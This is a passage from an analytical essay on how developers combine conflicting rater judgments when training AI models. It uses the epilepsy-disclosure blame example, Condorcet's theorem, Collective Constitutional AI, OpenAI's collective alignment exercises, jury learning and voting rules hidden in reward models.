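| 3 | 80% | 90% | 89% |
| 101 | 60% | 98% | 75% |

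The large gap in the last row comes from cases where the employee really is blameworthy. A rater who is right 60% of the time on each condition will accept both only 36% of the time. Most raters therefore reject blame, and with 101 of them the majority is almost certain to be wrong. The premise-driven procedure avoids this because it corrects the raters' mistakes on each condition before combining the conditions.

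In the version with three conditions, each condition wins by two votes to one, but all three raters reject blame. Suppose each condition was as likely to hold as not before the vote, and each rater is right with probability *p*. After a two-to-one vote, a condition holds with probability *p*, so all three hold, and blame is correct, with probability *p*³. If raters are right 60% of the time, that probability is 22%, and the premise-driven verdict is probably wrong. If they are right 80% of the time, it is 51%, and blame is slightly more likely than not.

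The case for blame is much stronger in a larger group with the same pattern of opinion. Suppose there are 30 raters, ten with each of the three views, and each is right 60% of the time. The raters then support each condition by 20 votes to 10, so each condition is about 98% likely to hold, and all three are about 95% likely to hold together. Blame is then the best-supported verdict, even though all 30 raters reject it.

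This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If 30 people judged each condition separately, it would be extremely unlikely for every one of them to reject exactly one, so this pattern is a reason to suspect that the assumption is false. The calculation also assumes that the raters infer blame only from the conditions. If Amira has a direct sense that the employee did nothing wrong, her verdict on blame is further evidence, which the premise-driven procedure ignores.

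A model's verdict may therefore be evidence of what is right even if no rater holds it, but only if the verdict follows from well-supported premises. The reward model that penalised honesty, which every rater valued, doesn't meet this condition, because its verdict came from the way it fitted its data.

Even when Condorcet's assumptions hold, it may be unwise to adopt a majority's views wholesale. Pettit (2006), in *When to Defer to Majority Testimony — and When Not*, contrasts two cases. In one, you remember a car going through a red light, but most of the other equally well-placed witnesses say the light was green. You should probably defer to them. In the other, you believe that abortion is gravely wrong, but most people whom you consider equally informed and impartial disagree. Pettit assumes for the sake of argument that there is a fact about whether it is wrong, and still thinks you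 shouldn't change your mind just because you are outnumbered.

The difference is that the belief about abortion is connected to many others. If you change only that belief, it will clash with the rest. If you adopt the majority's view on every connected question, you may end up with a contradiction, because the majority's views aren't always consistent with each other. You could change one belief and then adjust the others to fit, but the result may depend on where you start. Suppose you think the employee caused no serious harm, had an adequate justification and isn't to blame. If you defer to the majority about harm first, nothing else has to change, and you end up believing that there was serious harm and an adequate justification. If you defer about justification first, you end up believing that there was neither.

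Pettit thinks it is safer to defer only to a large majority, such as 70%, though the required size depends on how many questions are connected. If a model outputs "blameworthy" without the vote shares, its users can't tell from its output whether the majority was large enough.

### Is there a correct answer to find?

Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer that doesn't depend on how people vote. Many philosophers doubt that moral questions have such answers. If they don't, it makes no sense to say that a rater is right 60% of the time, and the calculations above don't apply to moral verdicts.

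Coyne thinks this varies from question to question. Raters can supply evidence about matters of fact, such as whether a chatbot has given the correct dose of a medicine. They can also supply evidence about what some community finds offensive, which determines whether a phrase is offensive. But if reasonable people persistently disagree and neither the facts nor a community's standards settle the matter, Coyne thinks it is a mistake to treat raters' answers as evidence, and that the developer should either rely on its own judgment or give the raters some authority.

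If moral standards are like standards of offensiveness, a verdict that no rater holds is even harder to defend. Suppose blame depends entirely on what a community would think of the employee. If Amira, Ben and Chloe are typical members, their rejection of blame nearly settles the question, and no calculation about the three conditions could overturn it.

People who believe in objective moral facts face a different problem, because they have no answer key to check raters against. They can't test whether raters are right 60% or 40% of the time, and pooling helps in the first case but does harm in the second. Measuring how often raters agree doesn't help, because two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is independently right with probability *p*, they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 52% whether *p* is 60% or 40%.

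The theorem may still help with the factual parts of a moral question. Several informed people are probably more reliable than one on whether the driver found a job he liked better, or whether the company had always moved drivers with medical conditions to desk jobs. The case for pooling is much weaker on the moral question of how much those facts excuse the employee.

### Accepting a verdict that one thinks is wrong

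A model might instead represent people because they have authorized it to. Its verdicts wouldn't have to be correct, but people would have to stand by some that they think are mistaken, which can look irrational.

The philosopher Richard Wollheim raised this puzzle in *A Paradox in the Theory of Democracy* (1962). He pictured democracy as a machine that takes in every citizen's choice and produces one policy. Suppose a town can afford either a bypass or a tram line, but not both. A voter thinks the town ought to build the bypass, but the majority chooses the tram line. Because she accepts democracy, she also thinks the town ought to build the tram line. She hasn't changed her mind about the bypass, so she seems to believe the town ought to do two incompatible things.

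Wollheim answered that her beliefs rest on different kinds of principle. She favours the bypass on a *direct* principle, which is based on what a policy is like. She supports the tram on an *oblique* principle, which is based on how people chose the policy, for example by a majority vote. He thought that a person could hold both beliefs without contradiction, as long as the principles were compatible.

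A person can endorse a verdict directly, by agreeing with it, or procedurally, by supporting the procedure that produced it. A rater can think it was fine to keep extra money from a cash machine and also think the model should output "wrong", because they support the procedure. The model's verdicts can therefore have authority even if no rater agrees with all of them, since people who accept majority rule expect to lose some votes.

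Raters can use such a procedure to authorise an answer for the model to give, but their agreement doesn't make the employee blameworthy. Wollheim's puzzle is about what a town should do, and a town has to do something, whereas "She is blameworthy" is a claim about a person. Similarly, a judge who dissents from a ruling can accept that the court's order should take effect and still believe that the defendant did nothing wrong.

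It is harder to explain why raters should accept a verdict that none of them holds than one that only a minority rejects. The voter who wanted the bypass has a reason to accept the tram, because getting her way would be unfair to the majority. If all three raters reject blame, dropping the verdict would be unfair to no majority. They might still stand by it because they had agreed in advance to let the conditions decide, or because they had judged other people by the same conditions and wanted to be consistent. But they could also unanimously agree to drop it, and it is hard to see why anyone else should then insist on it in their name. A procedure that gives them no chance to drop it has a weak claim to their support.

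### Who accepted the procedure?

Procedural endorsement requires people to know about the procedure and to support it. The Reddit users whose votes went into ETHICS knew nothing about the procedure, and paid raters have usually agreed only to label replies. A rater could also support majority voting but object to how the developer used the votes. Even an informed rater who accepted majority rule would have no reason to accept a verdict from a badly fitted reward model.

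Coyne doesn't think a lone rater has any authority just from being a rater. A group of raters might have some if the developer picked them at random, or to represent the population, and agreed to be bound by their answers. Coyne calls such a group a "mini-legislature" and notes that some philosophers would choose real legislators by lot.

It is harder to explain how the raters' acceptance could bind people who were never asked. Laws bind citizens who didn't vote, but those citizens were entitled to vote and can help remove the government at the next election. Choosing raters by lottery offers something similar, since everyone in the population has the same chance of selection, but people outside that population have no chance. If a developer draws its raters from the United States and sells its model in Kenya, the raters' acceptance gives Kenyan users no reason to regard the model's answers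 as theirs.

### What developers have claimed

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write the rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes the exercise, which used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers sought a sample representative by age, gender, income and region, but kept only people who had recently discussed or read about generative AI. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275.

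The participants fell into two groups with different patterns of opinion. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, explain that they scored each statement *s* by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

score(*s*) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

A statement with 95% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.76. If support in the second group falls to 60%, it scores 0.57, however small that group is. The researchers kept statements that scored at least 0.723. They chose this cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as the one Anthropic's staff had written. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, for example to choose the reply that "most provides balanced and objective information", and trained a small model to follow them.

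This method protects minorities better than a simple majority vote. A statement could pass only if at least 72.3% of each group agreed with it. Two opposed statements, one prioritizing the common good and the other individual liberty, both failed. If every participant had voted consistently on every statement, no three statements that passed could have been incompatible, because three incompatible statements can't all have more than two thirds support. Four incompatible statements could have passed, because four can each have up to 75% support.

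There may still be no participant who accepts every principle in the public constitution. The average participant voted on only 34 statements, so most people never considered many of those that became principles. If someone had a 90% chance of accepting each principle, independently of the rest, the chance of accepting all 75 would be about 1 in 2,700. Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) also noted that the document contained somewhat contradictory ideas. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they included principles independently of one another and left the trade-offs to the model. The participants therefore had a say about honesty and kindness, for example, but not about which should take priority when the two conflict.

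Anthropic thought this might be one of the first times that members of the public had collectively directed a language model's behaviour through written rules. "Directed" suggests authority, and there is some basis for that, since participants knew the process would produce rules for a chatbot and each had an equal vote. But they voted only on statements, not on the scoring formula, the cut-off or the rewording. The exercise also didn't bind the company, whose commercial chatbot, Claude, still relied on principles curated by employees. Huang and colleagues are more cautious and try to avoid claiming that their participants represent the will of the American public.

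Huang and colleagues gave survey questions to a model trained on the public's principles and to one trained on Anthropic's. The public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to Americans' answers than the other model's were, across the political spectrum. They think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the public's wish for an impartial chatbot. A model that represents people's wishes about how it should behave may therefore be worse at representing their opinions. The researchers had no direct measure of how well the model followed its principles, so it is also uncertain how much the public's principles affected its behaviour.

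OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a similar exercise on the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each ranked four replies to between 5 and 20 prompts. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Researchers and an automated system turned the biggest disagreements into proposals for changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

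The 80% figure is evidence that the document fits these people's preferences fairly well, but it may overstate the fit. OpenAI points out that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how its reasoning model read the document. The figure also doesn't measure how often the company's chatbots follow the document in practice.

In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about preferences and had no authority. The company was free to reject what they wanted, and it didn't check the final proposals with them. There can be good reasons for this, since someone who ranks replies one prompt at a time isn't considering whether a permissive rule would make mass political manipulation easier, and OpenAI's reviewers were. But greater legitimacy is a key goal of OpenAI's work, and good evidence about what people want isn't the same as their permission. *Our approach to the Model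 Spec* says that OpenAI is investing in such exercises "to help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves, but consulting a thousand people doesn't give humanity much control if the company may set aside their answers.

OpenAI's next project, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), made a more modest claim. It used the same group of participants, who had also rated criteria for a good reply to each prompt and written some of their own. The researchers released the full set of about 15,000 criteria, many of them in conflict, and a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one original criterion called for no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another called for relevant Islamic context. The shorter version includes neither.

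The shorter version is easier to apply, but it is coherent because of how its contents were selected. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants, and they don't claim that either version represents what everyone wants.

They also tested the criteria on new replies. Scores based on the criteria ordered pairs of replies the same way as the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time, but agreed with individual raters' choices only a little over 60% of the time. This gap doesn't mean that the scores were poor, because even a good score can match a crowd much more closely than it matches the people in it. If raters split 60 to 40 on every pair, a score that always sided with the majority would match the crowd every time but individual raters' choices only 60% of the time.

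Anthropic now describes the source of its rules in terms closer to extension. In January 2026 it published an 84-page constitution for Claude, after consulting more than a dozen outside reviewers, including a California judge and a Vatican official. One of the reviewers, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, said the company had been open that the document doesn't flow from the governed, as a political constitution should, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). Anthropic also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, according to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). That group is far larger than the 1,000 Americans of 2023, but people who tell a company what they hope for from AI don't thereby authorize it to speak for them.

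Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes giving real authority to a council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, researchers and members of the public with enough signatures. Companies could ignore the choice, but only models that followed one of the three would be eligible for federal contracts. Council members would know what their votes were for, and no company could veto the consequences of their decisions. Because they would choose whole documents, they could also consider how the principles in each one fit together. However, the same models would probably reach users in many other countries, who would have had no chance of a seat.

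## Can verdicts be combined so that the result is somebody's view?

A developer who wants a model's outlook to belong to somebody could train it on one person's answers alone. It is harder to take every rater into account and still get a set of judgments that one of them holds. Some rules for combining verdicts attempt this, while others look only for a consistent set. The two-condition version of the epilepsy case is a good test of both kinds of rule because its majority verdicts (serious harm, no adequate justification, and no blame) are inconsistent.

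### Adopting the most representative rater

Endriss and Grandi (2014), in *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voters*, propose that a group adopt all the answers of the member who best represents it. The distance between two people is the number of questions on which they disagree. The *average-voter rule* picks the person with the smallest total distance to all the others. The *majority-voter rule* picks the person closest to the majority verdict on each question, even if those verdicts contradict one another.

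Only four judgment sets respect the raters' shared principle about blame:

| Judgment set | Disagreements with Amira | With Ben | With Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm, no justification, blameworthy (Amira's) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Serious harm, justified, not blameworthy (Ben's) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No serious harm, no justification, not blameworthy (Chloe's) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| No serious harm, justified, not blameworthy | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

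The average-voter rule gives a three-way tie. So does the majority-voter rule, because each rater departs from the majority on exactly one question. The developer has to break the tie some other way, perhaps by tossing a coin, and the employee is judged blameworthy only if Amira's view is chosen.

Ties are common when only three people judge each item. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, picking one winner per prompt gave reply A 57 wins and reply B 36. But B received more acceptances in total (220 to 212), and each reply had majority support on about 80 prompts. Tie-breaking probably explains much of A's lead.

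The main advantage of choosing a representative is that the result is always consistent if the raters are. Endriss and Grandi report that only rules that return one rater's full set of answers can guarantee this for every possible logical connection between the questions. A developer who uses such a rule doesn't need to know the connections, which helps when raters rely on unwritten moral principles. The rule also can't return a verdict that every rater rejects. Choosing a representative differs from a dictatorship because everyone's answers help determine who is chosen.

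The drawback is that the group adopts one person's whole outlook, including the unusual parts. In another of Endriss and Grandi's examples, 23 people vote on five proposals. Ten accept only the second and third, ten accept only the fourth and fifth, two accept only the first, and one accepts everything except the first. No proposal wins a majority. The two people who accept only the first come closest to rejecting all five, so the majority-voter rule selects their answers, and the group adopts a proposal that 21 of its 23 members reject. The average-voter rule avoids this by selecting the answers of one of the groups of ten.

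A developer could limit the damage by choosing a different representative for each topic. But the model's full set of judgments would then combine several people's views, and might again be one that nobody holds.

### Requiring more than a majority

A group can also avoid contradictions by accepting a verdict only when a large enough majority supports it. According to List's review, any required share above (*k* − 1)/*k* guarantees consistency, where *k* is the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set. In the epilepsy case, *k* is 3, so requiring more than 2/3 support is enough.

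"Serious harm", "no adequate justification" and "not blameworthy" each have the support of exactly two thirds of the raters. A verdict needs more than two thirds, which with three raters means all of them, so the group reaches no verdict on harm, justification or blame.

A larger group can reach some verdicts without accepting what follows from them. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters accept the first condition, 70 accept the second, and 40 accept both. The group then affirms both conditions but has no verdict on blame, which 40 raters accept and 60 reject, even though blame follows from the two conditions under the shared principle.

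The threshold also rises with the number of conditions, from 3/4 for three conditions to 10/11, or about 91%, for ten. List warns that small minorities can then block any verdict. In the three-condition version of the epilepsy case, though, the rule works rather well. It returns "not blameworthy", which all three raters accept, and gives no verdict on the conditions that divide them.

Even a very high threshold doesn't guarantee that somebody holds the combined view. In the earlier example of the crowd that voted on 20 posts, every verdict had 95% support, but no voter agreed with all 20. A trained model can also answer questions on which the group reached no verdict. Hendrycks and colleagues discarded scenarios on which their workers disagreed, but a model trained on the remaining ones will still answer a question about a scenario like those they discarded, unless the developer separately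 trains it to decline.

### Finding the closest consistent set

*Distance-based* rules select the consistent judgment set that has the fewest total disagreements with the raters' sets, whether or not any rater holds it. In the epilepsy case, the result is the same three-way tie, because the one consistent set that no rater holds has five disagreements, while the other three have four each.

Often, though, no rater holds the closest set. If the majority verdicts are consistent, no other set has fewer total disagreements with the raters' verdicts, so a distance-based rule returns the majority verdicts. If no rater sides with the majority on every question, no rater holds the resulting set.

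*A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* (Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues, 2015) points out that the rule can even return a verdict that no rater holds. For example, five raters might all think that a landlord wronged a tenant, each because of a different complaint. They agree that he wronged her if and only if at least one complaint is both true and serious. Each rater thinks one complaint is both and the other four are neither. "No" therefore wins by four votes to one on each of the ten questions about whether a given complaint is true or serious, and the rule returns the verdict that the landlord did not wrong her.

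If the group adopts one rater's set of verdicts, it disagrees with each of the other four raters on four questions, for a total of 16 disagreements. If it rejects every complaint and clears the landlord, it disagrees with each of the five raters on three questions, for a total of 15. The distance-based rule therefore clears him, although all five raters think he did wrong.

Lang and colleagues also describe a rule that avoids this. The *ranked agenda rule* takes the possible verdicts in order of support and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. Unanimous verdicts come first, so they are always accepted. In the landlord's case, the group starts from "he wronged her" and ends with one rater's complete set of verdicts. In the epilepsy case, the three majority verdicts have equal support, so whichever two the group considers first overrule the third. Each choice of two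 gives a different rater's set, so there is again a tie.

### Could the raters talk their way out of it?

All these rules accept the raters' views as they are, but the solution in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) depends on how those views relate to one another. It works when the raters can be lined up as described earlier, so that on every question those who say yes are on one side and those who say no are on the other. The rater in the middle holds the majority verdicts. List proves that, for such groups, majority voting is the only rule that meets anonymity and systematicity and gives verdicts that are consistent and, apart from ties, complete.

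We can't line up Amira, Ben and Chloe in this way, because anyone who is alone on a question has to stand at an end of the line. Chloe is alone on harm, Ben on justification and Amira on blame, so all three would have to stand at one of the two ends.

One change of mind could remove the contradiction between the majority verdicts. Suppose the three discuss the case, and Chloe persuades Ben that the harm wasn't serious. They can then be ordered Amira, Chloe, Ben, and the majority verdicts are Chloe's. If she instead persuades him that the disclosure wasn't justified, he will join Amira in blaming the employee, and the majority verdicts will be the ones he and Amira share. In both cases the raters still disagree, but the majority verdicts are consistent, and their content depends on who persuades whom of what.

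Some evidence suggests that discussion can have this effect. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) reports that discussion sometimes makes people's preferences *single-peaked*, a related pattern in which the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. List thinks that discussion could lead some groups, but not all, to an orderly pattern.

Lining raters up in a single order seems unlikely to work for a general moral model. Raters usually don't meet, and one order would have to fit their views on many subjects, when someone strict about honesty may be relaxed about privacy. List suggests a weaker condition, on which we split the questions into logically unconnected topics and line people up separately for each. The majority verdicts would then be consistent, but a different person might be in the middle on each topic, and perhaps nobody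 would hold all the verdicts.

### Models that keep the disagreement

A developer may not need to settle disagreements before training. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that predicts how each rater in a dataset would judge a new online comment. The developer specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six men and six women divided equally among four racial groups. The system repeatedly fills the seats with raters who fit, predicts their votes and combines the votes into a verdict. It also shows the predicted votes and can find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

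The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for toxic comments. Non-white people had 2.9 times as much representation on these juries as in the original dataset, and non-binary people had 31.5 times as much. The juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined ratings.

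Jury learning makes it clear whose judgments count, but it doesn't make the verdicts anyone's view. If Amira, Ben and Chloe formed the jury, their majority verdicts would still contradict each other. A developer who wanted a particular answer could also choose jurors like Amira. The jurors never see the case, because the system only predicts what they would say.

The method could still help a developer who wants to adopt a representative rater, because it predicts the answers each rater never gave. But it predicts them one comment at a time, so the developer would have to check that each rater's predicted answers are consistent.

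More recent work shows that a system can easily lose the disagreement again. Muhumuza and colleagues tested a model that learned to predict each of 106 annotators separately and then averaged the predictions. They acknowledge that averaging may erase minority views the model had learned. They suggest jury learning as a better test, but it needs demographic information that their dataset lacks.

Training on vote shares also preserves disagreement, and it predicted raters' answers more accurately in the experiments with photographs and texts. But the shares don't show which answers go together in one person's outlook. Halpern and Micha describe a 2025 method that tries to recover this by training several reward models, each with its own coherent ranking, and weighting them so that together they reproduce the vote shares.

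This works perfectly in the example of the friend whose husband is having an affair. Two thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A ranking can agree with at most two of these three preferences. To reproduce the shares, the models must agree with two on average, so every model must agree with exactly two. The only three rankings that do are the ones the raters gave.

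Two models can together reproduce the pooled votes exactly even though neither holds any rater's view. If half the raters rank the replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. Two models with the rankings B, A, C and C, A, B also split evenly on every pair, but no rater holds either ranking. The developer can rule this out only by recording which comparisons came from the same person.

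Developers more often sort raters into groups, by demographics or by patterns in their answers, and train a reward model for each group, but each model still pools the views of different people. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians, who split 49% to 48% between keeping the special privileges of Malays and indigenous peoples and treating everyone equally. Among young Malays, 73% wanted to keep the privileges, while 65% of young people in East Malaysia wanted equal treatment. Separate models would represent this division better than a single one but would still leave out the views of about a quarter to a third of each group.

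Taken to its limit, this approach gives each user a separate model. Halpern and Micha report that researchers estimate a user's preferences from a handful of comparisons, because no user supplies enough data to train a whole model. If the estimate is good, the model's outlook is that user's. But the model may reinforce what the user already thinks, so some researchers want to limit personalisation.

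### A system that acts still needs a rule

A chatbot that has learned several outlooks can sometimes present them all instead of choosing one. If a user asks whether the employee is blameworthy, it can explain why Amira thinks so and why Ben and Chloe don't. Halpern and Micha list this option along with three others: writing a statement that everyone can accept, using the outlook that best matches the user, and choosing an outlook at random.

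An assistant writing the employee's reference has to decide whether to mention the disclosure, so it can't just list three views. Gordon and colleagues make the same point about moderation. A system may predict that 40% of people will find a comment toxic, but it still has to remove the comment or leave it up. If it passes difficult cases to a human moderator, the moderator needs a way to decide them.

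Matching the outlook to the user doesn't help much when other people have a stake in the result. If a manager requests a job reference for an employee, the reference could follow the views of the manager, the employee or her next employer, and a developer who decides between them is choosing whose verdict counts.

Another rule is to draw a rater at random. If the system uses all of that rater's answers, it never contradicts itself, an advantage it would lose by drawing each answer separately. But a random draw could give different references to two employees who had done the same thing, and neither would easily accept luck as the reason.

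*Nash learning from human feedback* is a more systematic way to use chance. It replaces the reward model with a contest between versions of the chatbot, and looks for a mix of replies that raters would not, on balance, reject in favour of any other mix. For the three replies about the affair, that mix uses each one a third of the time, as in rock, paper, scissors. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) traces this idea to maximal lotteries, a voting rule Fishburn described in 1984. At least in its pure form, the method sets these proportions itself, whereas a reward model with three equal scores leaves them to whatever the chatbot learned earlier.

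### When a compromise is fairer than anyone's outlook

An example from Endriss and Grandi counts against the idea that a model ought to hold somebody's view if possible. Of 41 people voting on three proposals, 20 accept all but the first, 10 accept all but the second, and 11 accept all but the third. Each proposal wins a majority. Nobody accepts all three, but everyone gets their way on two of the three.

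If the group instead adopts the most common set of answers, 20 people get everything they want and 21 lose on two proposals each. Endriss and Grandi note that this total is only marginally worse, at 42 disagreements instead of 41. The two outcomes differ much more in how the losses are distributed. If the proposals are unconnected, it is hard to see what the 21 would gain from knowing that somebody agrees with the whole result.

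The case for compromise is weaker when the questions are connected. If the employee asked Ben why he thinks she caused serious harm but isn't to blame, he could answer that road safety justified what she did. But if a model gives all three majority verdicts, nobody could defend them together. Someone could adopt a consistent compromise and give reasons for it, even if nobody holds it yet. So a developer has good reason to insist on verdicts that a person could hold, but much less reason to insist that a rater already holds them.

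### Choosing the rule in the open

Many researchers in social choice, the study of how groups make collective decisions, care more that developers often don't choose a rule deliberately than about which rule they use. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the training formula a "hidden ballot". It cites Conitzer and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that reasonable people will keep disagreeing, so developers should look for a principled way to combine people's preferences rather than one true preference behind them. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) reports that developers rarely use social choice methods in RLHF, although Conitzer and colleagues have proposed a version of RLHF that would use them.

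Hidden rules can have effects that few people would choose. Halpern and Micha point out that the Borda count, which reward models implicitly follow, is sensitive to near-duplicates. Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply A to reply B. The developer then adds a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B, which every rater ranks just below B. A wins 60% of the votes against each of the other two replies. B wins 40% against A and 100% against its paraphrase, for an average of 70%. The reward model now scores B highest, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. A developer who samples many similar replies may cause this by accident.

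*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* also criticises Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution for offering no formal guarantees. Huang and colleagues chose their cut-off so that the document would contain 95 ideas. Applying the result about supermajorities would instead have meant basing the cut-off on how many of the statements could conflict at once.

Halpern and Micha warn, however, that a reward model can satisfy a voting principle while the chatbot trained on it doesn't. Making the rule public also lets people exploit it. List reports that a rule is safe from this kind of manipulation only if its verdict on each question depends solely on the votes on that question and extra support for a verdict never counts against that verdict. Supermajority rules meet these conditions, unlike the rules that choose a representative rater or the closest consistent set.

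Suppose the developer announces a distance-based rule and says Amira will win any tie. If everyone answers honestly, the employee is judged blameworthy. But if Ben falsely says the harm wasn't serious, Chloe's set becomes the closest, with three disagreements in total, and the employee is cleared.

That risk is small when raters have no stake in the answer. When they do, keeping the rule secret is a poor remedy, because the people it affects can't object to a rule that nobody outside the company knows. For example, an employee who sees only the word "blameworthy" has no reason to ask whether any rater actually blamed her, but she can ask if she learns that the model reached that verdict from votes on three separate conditions.
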